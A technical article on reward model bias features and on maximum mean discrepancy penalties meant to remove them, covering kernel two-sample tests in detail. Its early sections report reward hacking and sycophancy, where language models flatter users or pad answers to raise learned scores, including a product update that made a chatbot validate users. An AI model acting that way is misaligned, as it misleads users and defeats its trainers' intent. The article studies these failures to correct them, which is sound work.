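# Maximum mean discrepancy regularisation for removing bias features from learned rewards

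## Reward models and the bias features they learn

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) regularisation is a method for training reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers while it learns to write better ones. From people's choices between answers, a reward model learns to reward accuracy and helpfulness, but also features that happen to accompany the chosen answers, such as length, flattery or bold type. The language model then learns to produce those features. To correct this, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Beyond Reward Hacking* to add an MMD penalty to the reward model's training loss. MMD measures how far apart two distributions are, so the penalty grows when, for example, long and short answers have different distributions of scores.

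### From preference pairs to a score

Developers usually start with a language model that has been trained on a large body of text and then on a smaller set of good example answers. The next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses preference pairs. For each pair, a labeller sees a prompt x and two responses to it, and marks the better one. The better response is called the chosen response, and the other is called the rejected response.

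To build the reward model, developers take the language model and swap its last layer, which predicts the next word, for a layer that outputs a single number. The vector of internal features that feeds this layer is the representation, and the number is the score r(x, y) of response y to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

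Equal scores give each response a 50% chance. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response 73%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over all pairs of

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

This is the log-sigmoid or Bradley-Terry loss. It depends only on the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score under one prompt doesn't change the loss, so scores under different prompts need not share a scale.

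The second stage trains the policy, the language model that writes the responses. The policy samples responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO or GRPO makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective is the average score minus β times a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model it started as. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) write in *Loose lips sink ships* that the KL term keeps the policy to the kinds of response that the reward model scores accurately, and stops it from collapsing onto one high-scoring response.

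### How an empty phrase lowers the loss

The Bradley-Terry loss falls whenever the score gap agrees with the labels, even if the feature of the text that produces the gap has nothing to do with quality. Wang and colleagues built a simple data set that shows this. Each prompt contains a question and the user's tentative answer. In each pair, exactly one response opens with "Yes, you are right.", and that response is the chosen one in 80% of pairs.

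Take a reward model that can detect only this phrase. It has a single quantity to learn, the gap g between the score of a response with the phrase and the score of one without it, and its average loss is

−0.8 log σ(g) − 0.2 log σ(−g).

At g = 0 the model ignores the phrase and has a loss of ln 2 = 0.693. The slope there is σ(0) − 0.8 = −0.3, so the first training step raises g. The loss keeps falling until σ(g) = 0.8, at g = ln 4 = 1.39, where it is 0.500. The model has reduced its loss by more than a quarter without using the content of the answers.

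A model that judges content still predicts the label better if it also uses the phrase. Wang and colleagues placed the phrase at random with respect to content, so the log-odds from the two kinds of evidence add, and the best reward gap is the one the content supports, plus or minus 1.39. Suppose the content alone gives response A a 70% chance, and B opens with the phrase. The odds of 7 to 3 in A's favour shrink fourfold, to 7 to 12, and A's chance drops to 37%, which is the correct forecast of the label. The phrase stops helping only when the content alone makes the label almost certain.

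More data of the same kind does not help, because it only brings the estimate of g closer to 1.39. With n pairs, the standard error of the estimate is about 2.5/√n, which is 0.25 for a hundred pairs and 0.025 for ten thousand. Wang and colleagues therefore class this as irreducible error. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) treats the general case, with unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to fit any preferences of the Bradley-Terry form. The average score gap between answers that agree with the user and answers that correct the user then equals the average log-odds with which labellers favour the agreeing answers. A few pairs in which labellers overwhelmingly reject the agreeing answer can therefore outweigh many in which they mildly prefer it.

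Data in which the phrase appeared equally often in chosen and rejected responses would help, because the best g would then be zero. But an ordinary preference label records only which response won, not why, as *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out. The data therefore cannot separate a labeller who liked the phrase from one who liked something that came with it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) make the same point formally in *Reward Bias Substitution*: many reward functions explain the same comparisons, at any sample size.

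Shapira and colleagues suggest replacing human judgement with written rules or supervision by a model to avoid inheriting the labellers' bias, but this may be optimistic. *From Constitutions to Control* reports a reward model fitted to the preferences of Gemma, Google's open model, when it judged answers by the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, but the fitted reward model still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

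### The features on record

A bias feature, written Z, is a property that the designer decides should not affect the score. Wang and colleagues test length, sycophancy, concept words and demographic terms. Formatting is another bias feature, with a large literature of its own.

Length is the bias feature with the longest record in reward models. Shen and colleagues (2023) scored 4,000 model outputs and found that scores rose with length, which they attribute partly to annotators' preference for longer answers. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model and found a correlation of 0.533 between score and length on RM-Bench, a standard benchmark. This is harder to explain by annotator preference, because the chosen examples in their training data were shorter on average than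 the rejected ones, at 623 tokens against 707. The averages do not quite establish their conclusion that the loss itself is prone to such shortcuts, since a few very long rejected responses could raise the mean even if the chosen response was longer in most pairs.

Length bias can also reverse. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) tested five reward models, most of them near the top of current rankings, on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a correct answer padded to almost three times that length. An older reward model favoured the padded answer. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to counter a preference for length, penalised padding so heavily that they sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

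To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues gave the same five reward models questions on which each already ranked the right answer first, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models sided with the user between 23.7% and 63.3% of the time, where the ideal is zero, and two of the five did so more than half the time. Excluding the questions a model got wrong unaided makes this a fairly clean test, because ignorance of the answer cannot explain the switch.

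A reward model can learn a formatting bias from a small share of faulty preference pairs. Li and colleagues started from about 71,600 preference pairs and mixed in faulty ones. In 0.7% of the training pairs, a response in bold beat an identical response without it, and in 1.4%, a response formatted as a list beat the same response without the list. The resulting reward model scored the bold version higher 89.0% of the time and the list version higher 92.5% of the time. When they removed the faulty pairs and trained again, the rates fell to 49.0% and 52.5%. So small a share can have this effect because the two responses in a faulty pair differ only in format, and the model can reduce its loss on them only by scoring format.

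Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, give an example of how bias features can affect a single comparison between two answers to the question of why leaves change colour in autumn. One answer is plain and correct. The other is long, uses bold type and exclamation marks, and invents an "autumn hormone". A widely used reward model gave the false answer −3.0312 and the correct one −3.0468. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this gap gives a 50.4% probability of preferring the false answer, so the model was close to indifferent between the two.

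Concept words name topics that happen to correlate with a label. If most restaurant reviews that mention food are positive, a model can learn to label any review that mentions food as positive. Demographic terms matter when a score shifts with the race or gender named in the text. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) tests for this by putting "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of otherwise identical responses. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) held the response fixed and changed the race or gender of the person described in the prompt. They used prompts for which they had judged race and gender irrelevant to a good answer. A current reward model gave the same response a higher score under the "white" prompt than under the "black" one 69.0% of the time, and under the "male" prompt than under the "female"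 one 73.8% of the time.

Reward models reproduce human preferences to some extent, but there is evidence that they also favour bias features more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared how well a set of these features predicts the preferences of trained models and of people. The average correlation was +0.36 for the models and −0.12 for the people.

### What a policy does with the gap

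Reward hacking is the name for what follows: the policy finds ways to raise its score that do not raise the quality the score stands for. With the KL objective one can work out how strong the effect is, because the best possible policy has a known form,

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

where π₀ is the reference model. Each response keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

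Suppose answers with and without the phrase from the worked example, "Yes, you are right.", score alike in every other respect. By this formula, the odds that an answer opens with the phrase then grow by a factor of e^(1.39/β), or 4^(1/β). If the reference model uses the phrase in one answer out of ten, the optimal policy uses it in 31% of answers at β = 1, 64% at β = 0.5, and practically all of them at β = 0.1, although the labelling habit held in only 80% of pairs. Values of β well below 0.1 are common in practice (Lamparth and colleagues use 0.02 in one experiment), but real training stops short of the optimum, and the scale of the scores matters as much as β does.

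Shapira and colleagues collected prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. When the researchers sampled several fresh answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose with the number of samples on those prompts and fell on the others. The sign of the gap in average score therefore predicts whether optimising against a biased reward model will increase or reduce sycophancy on a given prompt.

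In the demographic case, a constant bonus for "male" prompts cancels out because GRPO, the algorithm Demir and colleagues used, compares only answers to the same prompt. A smaller effect remains, since a response gained extra score under the prompt for which the policy had written it. This rewards the policy for tailoring its answers to the group, and ordinary GRPO training did widen the differences between groups while raising the score.

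OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The company began withdrawing the update three days after release. Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because several things changed at once, it is unclear how much the ratings contributed. The offline tests and the trial with users had both looked good, which shows that the problem can get through review.

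### Who decides what counts as bias

Calling a feature a bias presupposes a true reward, the score a response deserves on the qualities the designer wants to count. Lamparth and colleagues define a feature as spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it when the prompt and all other features are held fixed. This definition is useful only once someone has specified the true reward, which preference data cannot determine. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, where they use "true" to mean the user's belief about what is true.

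Their own example shows how much depends on that belief. In the template for their sycophancy prompts, the user's tentative answer is correct. "Yes, you are right." is therefore accurate in every pair, and a labeller who liked seeing it would not be making a mistake. Treating the phrase as a bias feature means deciding that agreement by itself should earn no reward. That is reasonable, but another designer could want a tutor that confirms correct guesses.

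Other features need finer rules. Fein and colleagues want padding to make no difference to the score when correctness is the same, but they do not ask for scores that ignore length altogether. They want the effect of hedging on the ranking to depend on whether the answer is correct, so that "I'm not entirely sure" slightly lowers a correct answer's score and somewhat raises a wrong answer's. Demir and colleagues sorted 2,582 pairs of prompts, alike except for race or gender, by whether the difference ought to change the answer. They decided that it should not for 1,737 pairs (such as requests for cooking instructions), that it should for 379 (such as requests for notable women or men in film), and that either approach was acceptable for 466. They call these judgements contestable, and they chose not to publish their evaluation rubrics so as not to present them as ground truth.

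Once the designer has chosen Z, the reward model should still predict which response people prefer, as well as the relevant qualities allow, but its score should contain no information about Z.

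## The kernel two-sample statistic

A score contains no information about a two-valued bias feature, such as whether a response is long or short, exactly when the scores of the two groups of responses have the same distribution. In practice, we have only a sample of scores from each group. Deciding whether two samples come from the same distribution is called the two-sample problem. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues proposed the MMD for this problem in *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample-Problem* (2006), and the same five authors worked out the full theory in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2012). They tried it on gene-expression measurements, brain recordings and database columns, but the mathematics applies equally to reward scores.

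Below, P and Q are the two distributions, x₁, …, xₘ is a sample from P, and y₁, …, yₙ is a sample from Q.

### Why comparing averages is not enough

Short and long answers can have the same average score even when the score depends on length. Suppose every short answer scores 0, while half of the long answers score −1 and half score +1. Both groups average 0, yet the score determines whether an answer is short or long. This matters for training because the highest-scoring answers are all long, and a policy trained to maximise the score will learn to produce them.

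Comparing variances as well would catch this case but miss others. For example, if one group scores −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the other scores 0 with probability 3/4 and −2 or +2 with probability 1/8 each, both groups have mean 0 and variance 1. One could also compare third and fourth moments, but there is no natural place to stop, and the number of moments grows quickly when the data are vectors. A representation with 4,096 coordinates already has about 8.4 million distinct second moments.

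A more general approach compares the averages of functions of the data. By a standard theorem, P and Q are equal if and only if E f(x) = E f(y) for every bounded continuous function f. In both examples above, f(s) = |s|, capped at 2 to keep it bounded, has different averages under P and Q. They are 0 and 1 in the first example, and 1 and 0.5 in the second.

The family of all bounded continuous functions is too large to be useful with finite samples. If no value occurs in both samples, some bounded continuous function equals +1 at every x and −1 at every y, so the gap between the two sample averages is 2 even if P and Q are the same distribution. A useful family must be rich enough that some function in it has different averages under P and Q whenever they differ, and restricted enough that the gaps measured on samples stay close to the true ones.

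### The largest gap over a family of smooth functions

For any family F of functions, the maximum mean discrepancy is the largest difference in expected value that a member of F can produce:

MMD(F, P, Q) = sup over f in F of ( E f(x) − E f(y) ).

The supremum (sup) is the least upper bound, which here is the maximum. The function that attains it is called the witness function. Gretton and colleagues take F to be the unit ball of a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a space of functions built from a kernel.

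The examples here use the Gaussian kernel k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2), which has a bandwidth of 1. It equals 1 when a = b, 0.607 when the points are 1 apart and 0.135 when they are 2 apart. If one fixes the first argument at x and lets the second vary, the kernel becomes a function k(x, ·), a bell-shaped bump centred on x. The RKHS contains every weighted sum of such bumps,

f = Σᵢ aᵢ k(zᵢ, ·),

together with the limits of such sums.

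A Hilbert space is a vector space with an inner product, a generalised dot product that gives its members lengths and angles. (It must also contain the limits of its convergent sequences.) In an RKHS the inner product of two bumps is the kernel value of their centres:

⟨k(x, ·), k(y, ·)⟩ = k(x, y).

The squared length of f is therefore ‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ). A squared length cannot be negative, so this sum must be at least zero for every choice of points and weights. Kernels with this property are called positive definite, and the Gaussian kernel is one of them.

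The word "reproducing" refers to the rule ⟨f, k(x, ·)⟩ = f(x), meaning that the inner product of f with the bump at x gives back the value of f at x. For a weighted sum of bumps, the rule holds because the left side is Σᵢ aᵢ k(zᵢ, x), which is the definition of f(x).

The unit ball is the set of functions with length at most 1. This limit on length also limits how fast a function can change. The inner product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so every f in the unit ball satisfies

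|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ‖k(x, ·) − k(y, ·)‖ = √(2 − 2k(x, y)).

With the Gaussian kernel above, the values of f at two points 0.1 apart can differ by at most 0.1. However far apart the points are, the values differ by less than √2, because the kernel is always positive. The family therefore excludes the curve that jumped between +1 and −1 to separate two samples.

### The distance between two mean embeddings

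Searching an infinite family of functions for the largest gap sounds impractical, but in an RKHS the maximum has a formula. The derivation uses the mean embedding of P, the average of the bumps centred on draws from P:

μ_P = E k(x, ·).

The value of the mean embedding of P at a point t is the average similarity between t and a draw from P. For a sample, the embedding is the average of the kernel functions centred on the data points, much like a smoothed histogram. The embedding exists whenever E √k(x, x) is finite, which is always true for the Gaussian kernel because k(x, x) = 1.

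Because the inner product is linear, the expectation can move inside it:

E f(x) = E ⟨f, k(x, ·)⟩ = ⟨f, μ_P⟩.

The same holds for Q, and subtracting gives

E f(x) − E f(y) = ⟨f, μ_P − μ_Q⟩.

By Cauchy–Schwarz, no f of length at most 1 can make this larger than ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖. The function (μ_P − μ_Q)/‖μ_P − μ_Q‖ has length 1 and reaches that value, so it is the witness function, and

MMD(P, Q) = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖.

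The largest gap in expected value is thus the distance between two points in the function space. Squaring the distance and multiplying out gives

MMD² = ⟨μ_P, μ_P⟩ + ⟨μ_Q, μ_Q⟩ − 2⟨μ_P, μ_Q⟩.

Each inner product is an average of kernel values. For instance, ⟨μ_P, μ_Q⟩ = E ⟨k(x, ·), k(y, ·)⟩ = E k(x, y). If x′ is a second independent draw from P and y′ a second independent draw from Q, the result is

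MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y).

The formula compares the average similarity of two draws from the same distribution with the average similarity of two draws from different ones. It works for any objects with a positive definite kernel, including numbers, vectors, strings and graphs, so the same formula applies to a reward model's scores and its representations.

In the example where short answers score 0 and long ones −1 or +1, two short answers always have similarity 1. Two long answers have equal scores half the time and scores 2 apart the other half, so their average similarity is 0.5677. The scores of a short and a long answer are always 1 apart, so their similarity is 0.6065. So MMD² = 1 + 0.5677 − 2 × 0.6065 = 0.355. For the two groups with equal means and equal variances, the same calculation gives MMD² = 0.5677 + 0.6445 − 2 × 0.5321 = 0.148.

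The witness function also shows where two distributions differ. Gretton and colleagues plotted it for a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution with equal means and variances, using 20,000 sample points. The function was negative at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace density is higher, and positive in between.

### Which kernels detect every difference

The kernel determines whether the MMD can detect every difference between P and Q. A kernel is characteristic if the MMD is zero only when P and Q are equal, which means that no two different distributions have the same mean embedding.

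The linear kernel k(a, b) = ab is not characteristic. Substituting it into the formula gives

MMD² = (E x)² + (E y)² − 2 (E x)(E y) = (E x − E y)²,

which is the squared difference of the means. It is zero in both of the examples above. As *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) puts it in general terms, the embedding under a linear kernel keeps only the first moment, and under the polynomial kernel (ab + 1)² it keeps the first two. The polynomial kernel gives MMD² = 1 for short answers at 0 and long answers at ±1, because their second moments differ. For the pair with equal means and variances it gives exactly 0.

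For kernels that depend only on the difference a − b, there is a simple criterion, which one can see by rewriting the MMD in terms of frequencies. The characteristic function of P, φ_P(ω) = E exp(iωx), records how strongly P varies at each frequency ω, and it determines P completely. (Despite the name, it is a different idea from a characteristic kernel.) *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* shows that for such kernels the inner product of two mean embeddings is a weighted inner product of characteristic functions. It follows that

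MMD² = ∫ |φ_P(ω) − φ_Q(ω)|² Λ(ω) dω,

where the weight Λ is the Fourier transform of the kernel, up to a constant. If Λ were zero over a whole range of frequencies, two distributions could differ there without affecting the MMD. Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues (2009), in *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures*, prove that a bounded, continuous kernel of this type is characteristic if and only if the support of its Fourier transform is the whole space. The Gaussian and Laplace kernels both pass.

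A characteristic kernel guarantees that the MMD between two different distributions is above zero, but it can still be very small. The Gaussian kernel's weight Λ falls off steeply with frequency, so fine-grained differences between distributions contribute almost nothing to the MMD. For example, multiplying a standard normal density by 1 + sin(ωx) adds ripples that become finer as ω grows. With the kernel used here, MMD² between the plain and the rippled distribution is 0.101 at ω = 1, 0.014 at ω = 3 and about 0.000002 at ω = 6, although the ripples move roughly 30% of the probability at all three frequencies. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions on the kernel, there are distinct distributions with arbitrarily small MMD. They point out that such pairs can be hard to tell apart from finite samples even with a characteristic kernel.

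### Two estimates from the same samples

The formula for MMD² contains expectations, which one has to estimate from the data. Replacing P and Q with the samples themselves gives the biased estimate,

MMD²_b = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

The unbiased estimate leaves out the terms that compare a point with itself, and divides by the number of terms that remain:

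MMD²_u = 1/(m(m−1)) Σ_{i≠j} k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1/(n(n−1)) Σ_{i≠j} k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

We can compute both by hand for the samples {1, 2} and {0, 1}. The kernel value is 1 for equal points, 0.6065 for points 1 apart and 0.1353 for points 2 apart.

| Average similarity | Biased | Unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| Within {1, 2} | (1 + 0.6065 + 0.6065 + 1)/4 = 0.8033 | 0.6065 |
| Within {0, 1} | (1 + 0.6065 + 0.6065 + 1)/4 = 0.8033 | 0.6065 |
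| Between the samples | (0.6065 + 1 + 0.1353 + 0.6065)/4 = 0.5871 | 0.5871 |
| MMD² | 0.8033 + 0.8033 − 2 × 0.5871 = 0.432 | 0.6065 + 0.6065 − 2 × 0.5871 = 0.039 |

The estimates 0.432 and 0.039 differ only because the first includes the similarity of each point to itself, which is always 1. The term E k(x, x′) in the definition refers to two separate draws, so including these self-comparisons makes each sample look more tightly clustered than its distribution is. They make up a fraction 1/m of the within-sample terms when each sample has m points, which is half for the two-point samples here, so the two estimates converge as the samples grow.

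When P and Q are the same standard normal distribution, the average similarity of two separate draws is 1/√3 = 0.577, and the biased estimate averages 2 × (1 − 0.577)/m, or 0.845/m. For samples of two, that is 0.42, so the value of 0.432 is about what two samples of this size would give if they came from the same distribution. With 1,000 points in each sample, the average falls to 0.0008.

The unbiased estimate equals the true MMD² on average over repeated samples, but it is sometimes negative. If both samples are {0, 1}, the biased estimate is 0 and the unbiased one is −0.393. A negative value means that the two samples resemble each other more than independent draws from one distribution usually would. When P and Q are equal, the negative and positive values average to zero.

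The biased estimate is never negative, because it is the squared distance between the mean embeddings of the two samples. The original definition gives the same value. The embeddings of {1, 2} and {0, 1} differ by ½k(2, ·) − ½k(0, ·), because the terms for the shared point 1 cancel. This function equals −0.432 at 0, zero at 1 and 0.432 at 2, so its average is 0.216 on {1, 2} and −0.216 on {0, 1}, a gap of 0.432. Dividing the function by its norm, √0.432 = 0.658, gives the witness function and increases the gap to 0.658. This gap is the MMD, and its square is 0.432.

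The estimates are also dependable in high dimensions. Gretton and colleagues prove that the estimated MMD converges to the true MMD at a rate of 1/√m when both samples have size m, whatever P and Q are. For Gaussian kernels this rate does not depend on the number of dimensions. By contrast, Sriperumbudur and colleagues note that estimates of the Wasserstein distance, which measures the cost of moving one distribution onto the other, converge slowly in high dimensions, and that estimates of the KL divergence can converge arbitrarily slowly for some distributions. This is a strong argument for using the MMD on reward model representations, where there are thousands of coordinates and at most some thousands of examples.

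### From a value to a test

An estimate of 0.039 or 0.432 is hard to interpret without knowing what values to expect when P and Q are equal. A two-sample test makes that comparison. Its null hypothesis is that P = Q, which it rejects if the statistic exceeds a threshold. Rejecting when P and Q are equal is a type I error, and the level of the test, usually 5%, is the maximum allowed probability of this error. Failing to reject when they differ is a type II error, and the power of the test is the probability of avoiding one.

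The unbiased estimate varies around the true MMD², which is zero when P and Q are equal. Its spread shrinks like 1/m when they are equal and like 1/√m when they differ, so any fixed difference stands out once the sample is large enough. In large samples, m times the estimate behaves under the null hypothesis that P = Q like an infinite weighted sum of squared normal variables, with each square shifted to have mean zero. The weights depend on the kernel and on the unknown distribution P, so exact test thresholds cannot be tabulated in advance.

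Gretton and colleagues derived one threshold that holds for every P. For samples of equal size and a kernel with values between 0 and 1, the test at the 5% level rejects when the biased MMD (not squared) reaches

√(2/m) × (1 + √(2 ln 20)) = 3.45 × √(2/m).

The test is very conservative because it is so general. The MMD with a Gaussian kernel cannot exceed √2, so with fewer than 12 points in each sample the test never rejects, however different the data. With 1,000 points in each sample, the threshold is 0.154, while two samples from the same standard normal typically have an MMD of about 0.03.

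A permutation test takes the threshold from the data instead. It pools the two samples, shuffles them, splits them into groups of m and n points, and recomputes the statistic. After 199 shuffles there are 200 values, including the original. The test rejects at the 5% level if the original is among the ten largest. If P and Q are equal, the original grouping is statistically equivalent to any shuffled one, so its value is equally likely to have any of the 200 ranks and is among the ten largest 5% of the time. Chatalic, Letizia and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Nyström-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations*, prove that if ties are broken at random, the type I error is exactly the chosen level at any sample size.

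The four points in the samples {1, 2} and {0, 1} can be split into two groups of two in six ways. Four of these splits give the original value of 0.432, and the two that put both 1s together give 0.355. The p-value is therefore 4/6, which is no evidence of a difference. Samples of two can never give a significant result, because swapping the two groups leaves the statistic unchanged, so the p-value is at least 2/6. Rejecting at the 5% level takes samples of at least four, for which the smallest possible p-value is 2/70.

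The argument requires every ordering of the pooled data to be equally likely under the null hypothesis. This holds for independent draws, but reward model scores may violate it because two responses to the same prompt tend to have related scores. A shuffle that ignores the prompts would then give the wrong threshold.

A rejection means that a value this large would be rare if the distributions were equal. The difference may still be tiny, since with enough data the test will detect it. A failure to reject does not establish that the distributions are equal. Gretton and colleagues illustrate this with a construction that defeats every possible test. They draw m² points from P and let Q be the uniform distribution over those points. More than 60% of the time, m draws from Q contain no repeats, and they are then indistinguishable from m draws from P. Yet if P is continuous, P and Q are about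 as different as two distributions can be, because Q puts all its probability on finitely many points.

### How the test performed

In one set of experiments, Gretton and colleagues checked whether two data sets were similar enough to merge. Two comparisons used electrode recordings from the visual cortex of macaques, with and without nerve-cell spikes. The other two used gene-expression data, one from healthy and tumour tissue and one from two subtypes of cancer. The table gives the percentage of repetitions in which each test, at the 5% level, missed a real difference.

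| Data | Points per sample | Dimensions | MMD, resampled threshold | MMD, threshold valid for every P | t-test on means | Friedman–Rafsky runs test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural data I | 4,000 | 63 | 0.0 | 38.0 | 42.0 | 0.0 |
| Neural data II | 1,000 | 100 | 3.3 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 0.8 |
| Healthy or tumour | 25 | 12,600 | 1.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 2.8 |
| Cancer subtype | 25 | 2,118 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

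The researchers computed the resampled threshold with a bootstrap on the pooled data, which is closely related to the permutation method. The t-test compares only the means. The Friedman–Rafsky test connects all the points into a tree with short links and counts how many links join points from different samples.

The MMD with a resampled threshold missed at most 3.3% of the differences, which was about as good as the Friedman–Rafsky test and far better than the t-test. With the threshold that holds for every P, the MMD was nearly useless on three of the four data sets, so the choice of threshold mattered as much as the choice of statistic. The t-test's failure on the gene-expression data is weak evidence that comparing means is not enough, because 25 points are far too few to estimate how thousands of measurements vary together. Its failure on the second set of neural data is better evidence,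 since 1,000 points in 100 dimensions should allow a reasonable estimate.

When both samples came from the same source, the resampled test wrongly rejected 3.5% to 5.4% of the time on three data sets, close to the intended 5%. On the cancer-subtype data it wrongly rejected 0.9% of the time, so the threshold was too strict there. A permutation threshold would avoid this problem because its level is valid even for small samples.

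### Cheaper and more sensitive versions

Both estimates compare every point with every other, so doubling the data quadruples the work. With 10,000 points in each sample, they need about 200 million kernel values. Gretton and colleagues also offer a linear-time version, which takes two x's and two y's at a time, computes

h = k(x₁, x₂) + k(y₁, y₂) − k(x₁, y₂) − k(x₂, y₁),

and averages h over all such blocks. The same 10,000 points then need only 20,000 kernel values. The average follows a normal distribution in large samples, so the threshold is easy to find, but the estimate is much noisier. For {1, 2} and {0, 1} there is a single block, and h is 0.078 or 0 depending on which y comes first. The average of the two is 0.039, the full unbiased estimate.

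On three of four data sets, the linear-time test needed far less computation than the quadratic test to reach a given rate of type II errors, although it needed many more data points. On the second set of neural data, the two tests needed about the same amount of computation. Gretton and colleagues therefore recommend the quadratic test when data are scarce, and the linear-time test when data are plentiful and computing time is limited.

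Newer methods weaken this trade-off. Chatalic and colleagues select a small set of landmark points from the pooled data and project each point's bump onto the bumps of the landmarks. Each data point becomes a short list of numbers, and the MMD becomes the distance between two average lists. One pass over the data then covers the original grouping and all the shuffled ones. They prove that, if the data are regular enough for a modest number of landmarks to represent them, the test detects differences as small as any test could, up to a constant factor, in less than quadratic time. On simulated particle-physics data with up to 40,000 points, it matched the best earlier fast method. On samples small enough to run the exact test, the approximation caused no visible loss of power.

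*A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Chatterjee and Ramdas, 2025) proposes a test that needs no shuffling. Its statistic goes through the data in order and evaluates each new pair of points with a witness function estimated only from the earlier pairs. Under the null hypothesis, each new term has mean zero given the earlier terms, and the standardised total follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, so the test rejects at the 5% level when that total exceeds 1.645. The test still compares all the points with one another, but only once, and its power in the paper's simulations was slightly below that of the full permutation test.

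Another weakness of the statistic is that it relies on one kernel, which may detect differences well at one scale and poorly at others. In *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests*, Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2023) compute the statistic with several kernels and combine the results, adjusting for the variances of the estimates and the correlations between them. In their simulations, the combined test was more powerful than single-kernel tests across a range of differences and dimensions. However, adding kernels does not always help. In Chatterjee and Ramdas's own test, combining Gaussian kernels at three bandwidths raised power, but combining one Gaussian and one Laplace kernel did not.

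The original test is still practical for checking a few thousand reward model scores. Two samples of 2,000 need about 8 million kernel values, and each shuffle only adds up the same values in different groups. The landmark method and the normal threshold start to matter with tens of thousands of responses, or when a developer wants to repeat the check for many bias features and model versions.

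## Using the statistic as a training penalty

A two-sample test checks whether the MMD between two fixed sets of data exceeds a threshold. When the MMD is used as a training penalty, the data points are a network's outputs, which change at every step. Training uses the gradient of the MMD, which gives the direction to move each output to reduce the MMD, and does not use the threshold or the p-value. A kernel that is good at detecting a difference can still give a poor gradient for reducing it.

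### Earlier penalties of this kind

MMD penalties entered neural networks through domain adaptation, where a classifier trained on one kind of image has to work on another. *Deep Domain Confusion* (Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues, 2014) trained a network on labelled product photographs from Amazon and unlabelled webcam photographs of the same kinds of object. It added to the classification loss 0.25 times the squared MMD between the network's features for the two sources. The penalty compared only the average feature vectors, because no further kernel was applied to the features. Accuracy on the webcam images was 59.4%, against 52.2% for the best earlier method in the comparison. *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks* (2015) replaced the comparison of averages with an MMD that combined several kernels, and applied it to the last three layers of the network.

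*The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (2015) is closer to the reward-model problem. It aims to learn a representation with no information about a sensitive variable. If the label correlates with that variable, the information can leak into the representation, and the MMD penalty counteracts the leak. Reward models have the same problem when preference labels correlate with length.

*Training generative neural networks via Maximum Mean Discrepancy optimization* (2015) and *Generative Moment Matching Networks* (Li, Swersky and Zemel, 2015) used the MMD as the main loss to train networks that generate images. Much of the practical advice on bandwidths and batch sizes comes from this line of work.

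### One training step

Suppose Z is a binary feature, such as whether a response opens with "Yes, you are right." The network scores every response in a batch of preference pairs. The Bradley–Terry loss uses these scores pair by pair, as before. To compute the penalty, the program sorts the same scores into two groups by Z, evaluates the kernel on every two scores, and combines the average kernel values within and between groups into an estimate of MMD². It then multiplies this estimate by the penalty weight λ and adds the result to the loss.

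Backpropagation then computes the derivative of the penalty with respect to each score, and the derivative of each score with respect to each network parameter. It multiplies the two and sums over the scores to get the penalty's contribution to the parameter update. Both samples change during training because the reward model produces both. When an image generator is trained with the MMD, only the generated sample changes, because the other consists of real images.

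The penalty adds little computation. A batch of 256 scores has 32,640 distinct pairs, and computing one kernel value for each is negligible compared with running a language model on 256 responses.

### Which points the gradient pulls together

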